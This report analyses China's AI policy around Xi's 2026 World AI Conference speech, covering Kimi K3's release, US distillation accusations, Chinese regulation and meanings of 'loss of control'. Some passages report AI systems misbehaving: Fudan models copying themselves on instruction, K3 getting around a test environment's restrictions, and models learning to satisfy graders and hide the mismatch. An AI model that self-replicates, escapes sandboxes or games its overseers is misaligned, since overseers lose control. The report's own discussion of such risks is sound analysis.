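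The timing of K3's release could have an ordinary commercial explanation. WAIC attracts journalists, customers and investors, and Moonshot was preparing to go public soon. Many companies launch products at trade fairs to reach the same audiences. Beijing's city government promoted K3 two days after the release, but that doesn't show officials planned the timing, since they like to be associated with a success either way.

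Some details fit poorly with a carefully managed state event. Moonshot did not have enough computing power for the rush of new users, and Samm Sacks found its stand at the conference relatively bare. Moonshot released the weights a week after the conference closed, so when Xi spoke, the best example of Chinese openness was still available only as a closed service. None of this rules out an official having spoken to Moonshot privately. It is more certain, as Webster points out, that the government could have stopped the release and did not.

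### The accusation that Moonshot copied Claude

On 22 July, six days after K3 appeared, the White House science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of targeting Fable 5 through large-scale distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions, which can give it some of the stronger model's skill at a small part of the original cost. Kratsios called the alleged distillation "stealing proprietary US technology", and Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called it a "heist". The administration also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips outside China.

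*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 contained anything from Fable 5. China rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently (*Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, The News International, 2026). This is a general defence of the industry and does not address Moonshot's conduct.

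Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, gave a more specific answer. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes his sarcastic post on X, in which he pointed out that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and congratulated his company on training a leading model in 15 days. (It was already 16 July in Beijing.)

The argument is a good reply to the claim that K3 is simply a copy of Fable 5, because training a model of that size takes far longer than two weeks. It is a weaker reply to the claim that Moonshot used some of Fable 5's answers in training, because developers often add another model's answers near the end, when a few weeks can be enough. Fable 5 also had users before 1 July. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic switched the model off for everyone in June, after Washington barred foreigners from using it, and later restored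 it. Xian's dates also have no bearing on whether Moonshot learned from older Claude models.

Moonshot's footnotes show that its staff ran several tests on Fable 5, which means the company could get answers from it. Testing a competitor's product is normal, and nothing in the footnotes suggests that Moonshot trained on the answers. Moonshot also reports tests on Nvidia's H20 chips there, but not which chips it used for training.

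The Decoder raised the possibility that K3 is weak at hacking because it was distilled from American models. American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a developer training on their models' outputs would collect few good examples of hacking and many of ordinary programming. K3's results roughly fit that explanation, but they would also fit if its developer had simply put less effort into hacking.

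The best evidence that Chinese companies rely on distillation came four months later and concerns a different company, Z.ai. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that GLM-5.5 was late partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, The Business Times reported. Better safeguards would delay Z.ai only if it used output from American models. The source is anonymous and the delay may have other causes, but the account is more informative than anything Kratsios offered in July.

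Whether distillation is theft is a separate dispute. Shen cites posts on X in which several AI specialists call the accusations "political" or "reckless" and say that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Distillation is also common in the industry. A developer can still break a contract by doing it, because companies usually forbid it in their terms of use. Databricks, an American data company that offers Moonshot's own Kimi models, forbids customers to use the models' output to "build, train, distill" a competing model.

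### Could Washington stop American companies using Chinese models?

The accusation did not stop American companies from dealing with Moonshot. When the weights came out five days later, Interconnected reported that US companies were already agreeing to the contracts the new licence requires. As Schaefer noted, part of the attraction is the lack of cheap, open American alternatives.

The US government was by then debating ways to block or discourage the use of Chinese open models. A ban would be legally awkward. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, argues that courts might treat downloading an open model as receiving information, which the government has less power to block than a business deal. The K3 licence makes restrictions easier because a large cloud company now needs a contract with Moonshot to sell access to K3. Interconnected observes that Moonshot's request for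 a share of the revenue gives American regulators a transaction to regulate. The Commerce Department has a rule that lets it block technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries, and the government could also put Moonshot on a sanctions list.

### More users, or more say over the rules?

A popular model does not automatically let its makers set technical standards. Moonshot made K3's API compatible with those of OpenAI and Anthropic so that customers can switch to K3 without rewriting their software, though they can leave just as easily. That was sensible, but it means a Chinese company is following American conventions to win users.

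The same is true of safety testing so far. The most detailed public assessment of K3's hacking ability came from the British and American institutes. They could test the model without China's agreement, and their results shaped the discussion of how dangerous it was. China could gain influence over that discussion by publishing tests of equal quality on its own models.

Open models are more likely to help China in diplomacy. If governments ever negotiated limits on publishing powerful models, countries whose companies and universities depend on free Chinese ones would have reasons to resist without any persuasion from Beijing. But they would be defending their access to open models, not China's other positions, and they might object just as strongly if China imposed the limits.

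Dependence on Chinese technology, which Schaefer sees as an opportunity for Beijing, would be a stronger form of influence. Beijing can't withhold a model that people have already downloaded, but it can use their dependence as pressure by holding back the next version, and the October draft would give it a legal means. If it did so for political reasons, customers would learn that the supply of Chinese models is no more reliable than that of American ones, and China would lose much of the goodwill it had earned through openness. For now, customers choose Chinese models mainly for quality and price, and a long delay to the next ones could send them elsewhere.

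## Did Xi take up the risk of losing control of AI?

Xi asked countries to keep AI "always under human control", and at the end of the speech he called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Safety researchers use "loss of control" to describe AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop, but it has other meanings too in Chinese policy documents, so it's unclear from the phrase alone what he was worried about.

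### The risk vocabulary

| Chinese | Official English | Usual meaning in Chinese policy |
|---|---|---|
| 内生和衍生风险 | "inherent and secondary risks" | Faults within the technology, and harms that follow from its use |
| 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应 | "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response" | Watching systems for trouble, passing on the signs, dealing with an incident |
| 可控 | "controllable" | Human command, political control or home-grown technology, depending on context |
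| 始终处于人类控制之下 | "always under human control" | People can direct and stop the system |
| 失控 | "loss of control" | The system departs from what people intended, or they can no longer supervise it |

The fullest official description of loss of control is in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025. It describes a possible future AI that makes a sudden leap in intelligence, obtains outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes this passage and the proposed remedy, which is to prevent risks that "could threaten the survival and development of humanity" and keep AI always under human control. Xi used the same Chinese words about keeping AI under human control, which go back to his 2023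 Initiative, but left out the threat to humanity's survival.

Self-awareness is an odd thing to include. A system without any inner life could still resist being switched off, because it can't finish its task once it is off. Most safety researchers worry about that kind of behaviour whether or not the system is conscious.

Li Qiang, the scholar of military law who wrote the glossary (not the premier of the same name), found no established Chinese definition of loss of control in AI. He proposed defining it as a system failing to pursue the goals people intended, or people being unable to supervise it effectively and intervene. He also noted that the framework uses 失控 ("loss of control") differently, to mean the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons to terrorists. A government could work to prevent that spread by filtering training data and blocking dangerous questions,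 without studying whether operators can control a model.

Li then borrowed two tests from international law to show that "control" can mean different things. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it funds, equips and helps to plan the group's operations. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it ordered that act. By analogy, a government could have overall control of its AI industry through licences and inspections, while nobody had effective control of a particular action by an AI agent. Xi's phrase could refer to either kind of control.

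Rebecca Arcesati, in the DigiChina collection, sees Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" as a possible cue that he is concerned about safety flaws in the design of models. But the 2025 framework sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its application, and those derived from its application. It puts the risk of self-aware machines in the last group, with job losses and discrimination. If Xi was using these categories, loss of control, the danger that most worries safety researchers, would count as "secondary".

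### Had Xi said it before?

Xi's main statements since 2025 support, with one complication, Arcesati's finding that the speech was his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically.

| Date | Occasion | Monitoring, warning and emergency response | "Loss of control" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | Politburo session on AI | In the official summary | Not in the summary |
| 30 January 2026 | Politburo session on future industries | In the full text only | In the full text only, about technology in general |
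| 8 July 2026 | National science and technology conference | In Xinhua's English report | Not in the report |
| 17 July 2026 | World AI Conference | In the speech | In the speech, about AI |

The April 2025 session was the Politburo's first on AI since 2018, according to translators at Georgetown University's CSET. Xi told his colleagues that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and called for the same system of monitoring, warning and emergency response that he later recommended to the world. *Kekong*, "controllable", has two meanings in the summary, which CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* gives in Chinese and English. Xi used it once for chips and software that China can make without foreigners, and again for AI that is safe and reliable.

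Parts of the Shanghai speech repeat the April 2025 text almost word for word. In April Xi told officials to "hasten" the drafting of laws, application rules and ethical standards. Fifteen months later he told foreign guests that China was "continuously improving" all three.

In January, Xi warned about technology going out of control, but the warning covered a range of future industries, not just AI. The official summary of that Politburo study session had him asking officials only to "guard against related risks", in the translation in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. About four months later, the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, printed the full speech, 前瞻布局和发展未来产业 ("Planning Ahead for the Industries of the Future"), in which Xi named the risks as technology going out of control (技术失控), ethical misconduct and the abuse of data. The industries he listed included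 embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world), quantum technology, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces.

Arcesati's finding therefore holds, but the word "known" in it matters, because officials cut the phrase from one summary and may have cut it from others, including the one from April 2025. Chinese officials were already familiar with the idea. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo that April, warned at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to the *Special Edition* of AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing group Concordia AI. It is not known whether he told the Politburo the same thing.

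Xi had also sounded more worried shortly before the speech. On 8 July he told China's leading scientists that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was "increasingly evident". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) described this as a move from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong", a reading that relies heavily on the word "increasingly". Xinhua's English report of the same meeting, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), doesn't mention the double-edged sword, and risk takes up only two short paragraphs near the end of a long speech about self-reliance, talent and wasted research money.

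### A machine that disobeys, or people who stop thinking?

Arcesati doubts that China's leaders are worried about alignment as the international safety community understands it. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Training rewards a model for behaviour that looks right to the person or program grading it, so the model may learn to satisfy the grader rather than do what people wanted. Safety researchers worry that a more capable system could hide this mismatch until the system was hard to stop.

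She thinks the Party is leaning towards a wider idea of control, and cites as evidence an essay that Qiushi published on 15 July, two days before the speech. *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let Technology Always Remain a Human Tool") appeared under the name Wen Ping, a pen name for commentaries. Wen Ping asks whether people will give up independent judgement and submit to an algorithm's output. The essay's "deeper danger" is AI that decides who gets information, resources and opportunities while the public can neither understand nor question how it works. People would then become "data nodes" instead of masters of the technology.

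The partly Marxist argument is that machines are products of human labour that extend human abilities, so a model remains a tool however complex it becomes, and trouble begins when people treat it as an authority. The argument also draws on Confucius's line that a gentleman is not a utensil, useful for only one purpose. The proposed remedies are ethics reviews from research through to use, clear legal responsibility for companies, and better public understanding of AI.

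This is a serious concern, but it differs from misalignment, in which people try to keep control of an AI system and fail because it pursues something else. In the essay, people surrender control by relying on the machine too much. The two problems need different remedies. Teaching citizens to question a recommendation would not stop a model from deceiving its developers, and a perfectly obedient model could still leave its users unable to think for themselves. The two dangers can also reinforce each other, since people who have stopped checking an AI system's work are unlikely to notice when it begins to go wrong.

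The essay is a limited guide to Xi's meaning because it never uses the word 失控 ("loss of control") and comments on his speech of 8 July rather than the one in Shanghai. But it fits how the Party press later explained the Shanghai speech. In an interview in People's Daily on 22 July, the scholar Zhu Konglin took up Xi's question about thinking machines and answered that AI must always serve people and never dominate them. Zhu acknowledged that models can produce results people don't fully foresee, but said the risk lies in how people and AI interact.

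The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, read the speech with much more alarm. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) took Xi to be warning that AI could escape human control. The official English supports this reasonably well, but the Chinese is vaguer. Xi spoke of measures for guarding against loss of control without saying what would escape control or how. MIRI was collecting evidence that China wants to cooperate on AI, so it had a reason to prefer the clearer version.

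Xiaomeng Lu's reading falls between these two: she sees "a subtle but meaningful posture shift" and attributes it to the progress of Chinese AI. While Chinese models lagged, she argues, officials could treat the dangers of the underlying models as distant and regulate only their applications. Now that the models are close to the best in the world, a government that wants to lead on AI has to engage with the fears other countries share. Her explanation is consistent with Xi either fearing Chinese models himself or wanting to reassure foreigners about them.

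Xi first warned of technology going out of control in January, at a closed meeting of the Politburo, and the published summary left the warning out. Xinhua also left the double-edged sword comparison out of its English report in July. A leader who had adopted this language mainly to impress foreigners would probably have publicized it, including in English. This is decent evidence that the concern is real, though it does little to show whether Xi is thinking of machines that disobey people.

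His remedy suggests that he thinks of AI risk much as governments think of floods or industrial accidents, where officials watch for signs, issue warnings and send help. That approach suits harms that build up visibly, but it is weaker against a system that behaves well only while people are watching. This is why alignment researchers also try to examine what happens inside a model. A monitoring system could include that kind of work, but the speech does not require it.

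### What Chinese researchers are working on

Chinese safety researchers have been more specific than Xi. At the 2025 conference, leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" that called for red lines and for systems designed to be safe from the start. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, divides the risks of frontier AI into misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion", according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. A wide definition of control would combine the last two, which Yao lists separately. The Qiushi essay is almost entirely about cognitive erosion.

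Some of the experimental work is Chinese too. In December 2024 Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University gave two open models the tools to run commands on a computer and told them to make working copies of themselves. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in 90% of trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 50%. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment doesn't show whether they would copy themselves unprompted. But the official framework's description of an AI escaping control includes self-copying as a step, and models that are now two years old could already do it.

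A different Fudan group addressed superintelligence at the 2026 conference. On the day Xi spoke, the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance released *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026), by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues. They criticise the belief that AI is only a tool, because it makes people overlook how AI could change the basic conditions of human life. The Party journal Qiushi had published nearly the opposite view two days earlier.

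However, Yang and his colleagues are mostly philosophers, and their idea of the danger also differs from that of alignment researchers. Their main case is Jonathan Gavalas, an American who died by suicide after becoming emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot, and whose father is suing the company. They argue that this kind of risk grows within a relationship, so regulators can't estimate its probability in advance as they might for a mechanical failure. They propose "contracts" between people and AI systems that would detect ethical conflicts, pause the system and leave the decision to humans. A pause works only if the system complies, which alignment researchers find hard to ensure.

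On 19 July, Concordia AI launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform at the conference. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to AI Safety in China (2026). A higher index means more potential for harm, not that a model has escaped human control. Yang and colleagues summarise the group's risk management framework, which treats loss of control as one of four classes of risk, alongside misuse, accidents and systemic risks. Developers are supposed to set a yellow line and a red line for each risk and compare their models against them.

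Experts close to the state disagree about how urgent the risk of losing control of AI is. Around the end of 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence could slip out of control but, according to AI Safety in China, ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The same institution tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Shortly before, an expert at a leading national security think tank had warned that people could lose control of AI and that AI could cause great powers to misjudge each other.

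### After July

Arcesati suggested watching whether the speech led to more technical safety research or to tighter state control of the industry. By December there were more signs of tighter state control. In early September, China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and to the use of AI in biology, and the standards committee issued version 3.0 of its framework later that month. There was no public sign of new state funding for alignment research. But budgets take longer to appear than documents, and China publishes little about what its laboratories spend on safety, so this is only weak evidence that priorities had not changed.

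Developers' behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, which gives a company time to find problems before anyone can download the weights. But the release also coincided with the government's move towards export controls on AI, and a staged release has commercial benefits. The British and American tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability did not examine whether the model would resist correction or behave differently when it detected no monitoring. The 2025 framework already recommends that developers test regularly for loss of control, and published results from a Chinese company would be far better evidence than another speech of how the government understands the term.

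## Do China's own AI rules balance development and security?

The "fine steed" of Xi's speech is, in Chinese, a *qianlima* (千里马), a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li*, about 500 kilometres, in a day. He wanted AI to run both fast and steadily, an image for the formula of giving equal weight to development and security.

The thinking behind the formula predates China's AI rules. In 2014 Xi told the Party's new National Security Commission that development is the foundation of security and security a condition for development. On this view, a country needs wealth to protect itself and stability to grow. Officials have since applied the idea to most policy areas. In a guide to AI standards, which CSET translated, the government calls for standards that "coordinate high-quality development and high-level security".

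The formula doesn't help when development and security conflict. If an extra test would delay a model by three months, the company and the inspector can both cite the formula to support their side. In practice, the balance depends on what companies have to do before they launch a product and on which results officials have to deliver.

Regulators had to balance development and security in 2023, when they wrote China's first rules for generative AI. The April draft included fines of up to 100,000 yuan and a requirement that AI output be "true and accurate". The final version, three months later, dropped those fines and required only effective steps to improve accuracy. It also exempted organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. Along with these concessions to development, the drafters added "equal weight to development and security" as a principle.

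### What the rules require

China has no single AI law. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since 15 August 2023, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is also an office of the Communist Party. Its "measures" bind companies, while documents called "opinions", "guidelines" or "frameworks" mostly set out what the government wants and carry no penalties of their own.

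| Rules | Who must follow them | Before release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Measures, August 2023 | Services that generate content for the public in mainland China | Security assessment and filing, if the service could influence public opinion | Warning, order to correct, suspension; fines under other laws |
| Ethics review measures, December 2023 | Universities, institutes and companies doing ethically sensitive research | Approval by an ethics committee; outside experts also review listed high-risk work | Penalties under other laws; discipline by employers |
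| Labelling Measures, September 2025 | AI services, online platforms and app stores | Visible labels and hidden ones in the file data | Penalties under other laws |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | Operators of networks and online services | No AI-specific step | Up to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Developers and users of agents | Ways to detect, block and undo improper actions | None of their own |
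| Companion AI Measures, July 2026 | Services offering continuous emotional interaction | Safeguards for users; security assessment for large services | In the draft, warnings and then suspension |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Developers, providers and users, voluntarily | Recommended testing and risk grading | None |

The Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal rank of these but adds the least detail on AI. Its new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research and to strengthen ethics and security supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the article creates no detailed duties for companies but gives regulators a statutory basis for later rules.

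The maximum fine, about $1.5 million, is small for a large technology company. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches. Chinese companies have more reason to fear suspension, which can remove a product from the market overnight.

### One chatbot, from filing to launch

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China. It would first go through ethics review, because the 2023 measures require a second review by outside experts for certain projects, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion.

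The company must then file the model with the CAC. In theory, only services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" must file, but officials read this phrase broadly enough to cover almost any public chatbot. If the company had built its product on another firm's registered model, it could have used a simpler procedure with the provincial regulator. It would not have to file at all for a tool that only its own staff used.

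To prepare the filing, the company follows a technical standard that the national cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024. That standard became the basis of a national standard in November 2025. Under the 2024 text, the company must sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. People must also check at least 4,000 items from the whole collection, and 96% of them must pass.

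Next, the company tests the chatbot's answers with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Staff draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In two further tests, the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of ordinary ones. The 5% limit stops companies from avoiding trouble by giving users a chatbot that refuses everything.

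The company sends its results, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the provincial regulator, which runs its own tests on the model and forwards the case to the CAC in Beijing. An employee of a Hangzhou AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed its first review for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months. Still, the CAC had listed 346 registered services by the end of March 2025.

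The company must also label the chatbot's output, with a visible label showing that AI produced the text or picture and a hidden one in each file's metadata. Visible labels must stay on downloaded content, according to Mills (2026) in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but then becomes responsible for labelling it, and the company keeps a record for at least six months. App stores check the labelling before they list the app.

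If the company adds a virtual friend, it must follow the companion rules, which took effect two days before Xi's speech. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that these rules cover services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user, but not ordinary customer-service bots. The company must remind users that they are talking to a machine, take steps against addiction and give children and elderly people extra protection. It may not offer minors a virtual romantic partner. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) adds that such services may not generate content that triggers extreme emotions in children or encourages them to do unsafe things. A service with one million registered users needs a further security assessment, according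 to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

The chatbot might also become an agent that books train tickets and pays for them. China has no binding rules specifically for agents, but the May guidelines call for developers to get better at noticing, stopping and reversing an agent's mistakes. They also call for users to keep the final say over its decisions, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

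After the launch, the company must remove illegal output, retrain the model to prevent it and report the case to the authorities. Mills reports that in April 2026 the CAC had local officials issue warnings and correction orders over missing labels at several widely used apps, including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI, both from ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies. Regulators can also take down services that never filed, and Chambers says they are more likely to act if the service is popular or produces illegal content. The founder of the companion app Alien Chat faced criminal prosecution over pornographic material its AI generated.

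The procedure applies to services for people in China. The December 2025 draft of the companion rules did not cover products for overseas users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. A company could therefore sell an AI companion abroad with fewer safeguards than it needs at home. This helps exporters but fits poorly with Xi's call to protect people everywhere from AI's risks.

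### Development has the numerical targets

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the "AI Plus" programme, with targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It is unclear how anyone would measure adoption, but local officials have copied the figures into their own plans.

Two weeks after Xi's speech, Chongqing's city government published an AI plan for 2026–2030 that repeats the 90% target and sets another, a "core smart economy" worth more than 250 billion yuan. For security, the plan requires only that the system of governance and regulation be "basically sound" (基本健全) by 2030. Superiors will notice if officials miss either numerical target, but almost any collection of rules could meet the security goal.

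Manufacturing has its own programme. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), issued with seven other bodies including the CAC, calls for 1,000 advanced industrial agents and 500 model uses of AI in factories by 2027. The CAC also issued the guidelines on agents jointly with the planning agency and MIIT, and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presented them as part of AI Plus. The CAC therefore shares responsibility for spreading the products it supervises. This may help it write practical rules, but it also gives it a reason not to hold up a successful industry.

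The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030, extends this approach to regulation. It proposes "sandboxes", in which a company can try out a product under official supervision with some rules relaxed, and "trigger-based" regulation, in which officials step in when a particular event occurs or a threshold is reached. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, describes the aim as a "security core" inside a "development flywheel". In its account, wider use of AI drives innovation, which drives wider use, and security keeps this cycle from breaking down.

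China had 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, twice as many as six months earlier, according to Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025). This growth came almost two years after compulsory filing began, so the filing system hasn't stopped the industry from reaching the public. It may still have favoured large companies, which can more easily afford months of testing.

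The government sets few numerical goals for security, but regulators can block an AI service from launching to the public, and no adoption target overrides that decision. The government pushes hard for growth while keeping the power to stop any particular product.

### Why is there still no AI law?

The State Council planned to submit a draft AI law to the legislature in both 2023 and 2024. Many observers expected a law in 2024, but China instead moved towards a patchwork of sector rules and technical standards, as MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026* describes.

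Chinese lawyers call this "small-incision" legislation, meaning a narrow rule for each problem as it appears. This approach is fast. The CAC published its draft rules on companion AI on 27 December 2025, and the final version followed on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins. The EU began work on its AI Act in 2021 and in July 2026 postponed important parts until December 2027 and August 2028. Narrow rules are also easier to revise if they hurt an industry.

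The patchwork also has drawbacks. A company with one chatbot may have to consult half a dozen documents from different agencies, as the Hangzhou example shows. DPEX Network's *China’s AI Regulation Shift* credits the approach with speed but warns that most of the legal burden falls on technology companies. The rules also leave open some questions that only the legislature can settle properly, such as who pays when an agent causes damage.

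Chinese officials made stronger promises of an AI law as 2026 went on. In March the legislature planned only to step up research on one, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). By May the State Council had put faster work on "comprehensive" AI legislation on its agenda. IT Home reported that on 31 July, two weeks after Xi's speech, a spokesman for the national planning agency promised to speed up the AI Law.

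Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director at the same agency, repeated the promise on 3 November. Wang said the future law would form the main pillars of a wider legal system, with separate rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Caixin reported that China still had no national AI law at that point. Scholars at Zhejiang University had published a proposed text in October, following an earlier one from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, but the government had not published an official draft. A law could consolidate the existing rules without replacing them, so under Wang's plan the Hangzhou company may have to follow the new law as well as the existing rules.

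### How much of "security" is censorship?

The Generative AI Measures require services to uphold the Party's "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, users quickly found that it would not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

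Politics accounts for eight of the 31 risks in the filing standard. These are classed as violations of core socialist values, and they include terrorism and violence as well as subversion. Another nine risks concern discrimination, seven the violation of people's rights (such as privacy), five unfair commercial practices, and two the reliability of AI in sensitive uses such as medicine. So most of the list would look familiar to a European regulator. But a company needs at least 50 test questions for each political or discrimination risk, compared with 20 for each of the others.

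Some of the questions that the chatbot must answer also concern China's political system and history, and the regulator has to find its answers acceptable, so it can't pass by avoiding politics. A company can't skip the political tests and take only those for discrimination or privacy, because they are all part of the same filing.

This mixture is official policy. In a September essay, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed a threat to the country's political regime among AI's six main risks, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). Even the companion rules, which mostly protect lonely or young users, include national security among their aims. A draft of the rules banned content involving illegal religious activities, along with obscenity and gambling, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern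 human-like AI* (2026).

Political control also takes up developers' time and money. DPEX Network notes that they have to pay people to remove politically unsuitable material from training data. Such control can conflict with safety in the ordinary sense too, because a chatbot that gives a false or partial account of history is less reliable, and the user may have no way to tell.

Defenders of China's approach point out that China acted early. It had rules for recommendation algorithms in March 2022 and for deepfakes in January 2023. Its labelling duties began in September 2025, eleven months before the EU's main transparency duties. The United States has no comparable federal law. In a June 2026 executive order, the president asked developers to share some new models with the government up to 30 days before release, but Mills notes that sharing is voluntary.

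Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to write the safety framework, defends the system as "agile governance" that develops alongside the technology and leaves room for mistakes. Li was speaking to the state broadcaster (CCTV News, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026), but the record supports part of the claim. Carnegie Endowment (2026) said the draft rules on AI companions significantly expanded regulation beyond content control to wider social risks. Few governments had binding rules on emotional dependence on chatbots when China's took effect.

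Acting early is a weaker defence of the CAC than it sounds, though. The regulator could move quickly partly because it already had the staff, legal powers and relationships with companies that it needed to censor the internet, and its speed doesn't justify that censorship. Still, rules that keep children out of virtual romances or help viewers recognise fake videos benefit those people whatever else the regulator does.

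China's rules are strictest about what AI tells the Chinese public and much looser about what the most capable models can do. Xiaomeng Lu writes in the DigiChina collection that China still imposes only "modest requirements" on foundation models, the general-purpose systems that companies build products on. China is no longer among the first to regulate in this area, as California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026.

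### Did the rules tighten after the speech?

Kendra Schaefer forecast more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what developers may publish. Four measures between August and early December are relevant to that forecast.

| Date | Measure | Status | Bearing on testing or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Voluntary | Recommends more testing |
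| 16 October | Export controls on AI technology | Draft, but companies must already register some exports | Could delay or block the release of weights |
| 3 November | Planning agency's programme for AI rules | Announcement | Promises safety standards for a model's whole life cycle |
| 26 November | Data rules for AI | Draft | Aims to make data easier to use for training |

The new framework comes closest to her forecast on testing, though none of its measures are compulsory. The standards committee prepared it under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Li Yangchun described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found growing concern about misuse of open models in the previous version.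 Mills reports that version 3.0 adds a mechanism for managing the risks of agents.

Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's own technical centre, acknowledged to CCTV News that China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. The filing system had been running for three years without these basic safety checks.

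The November announcement combined stricter and looser rules. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, but the government would give them transition periods and create sandboxes for individual industries. The draft data rules lean towards development. Xinhua reports that their twelve measures would help companies use data lawfully for training and encourage them to pay for it, though they also include controls on the risks of AI output.

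Schaefer was therefore right about the direction, but none of these measures made capability testing compulsory. The export controls best support her prediction about releases, although they aren't purely a safety measure. The short time since the speech explains only part of the delay. The CAC took less than four months to turn its companion draft into binding rules, so it could at least have published a draft on capability testing by December if it had thought testing was urgent.

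The speech may not have caused the tightening that occurred. The State Council had put faster AI legislation on its agenda in May. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities had also begun building a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models, by 13 July. The companion rules and the April action over labels also preceded the speech. Xi probably gave officials more reason to continue what they were already doing.

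In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported. Chinese rules still left this kind of test optional. China's filing tests concentrate on training data and the chatbot's answers, so a model could pass them without anyone discovering that it can get around such restrictions.

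## How did China carry its message to the United Nations and to Washington?

Xi wanted countries to agree on a global framework for AI "at an early date". On the day of his speech, Chinese officials released four documents in Shanghai that set out what international cooperation on AI might include. Over the next four months they took the message to the UN, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and President Trump.

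### The four Shanghai documents

| Document | Who issued it | What it asks for | Did other states agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair's Statement | China, as host of the conference | Cooperation on 15 subjects, from data to terrorism | It names guests but no endorsing states |
| AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan | The national planning commission (NDRC) and other Chinese departments | Shared data, computing power, training and standards | No, it is a Chinese government plan |
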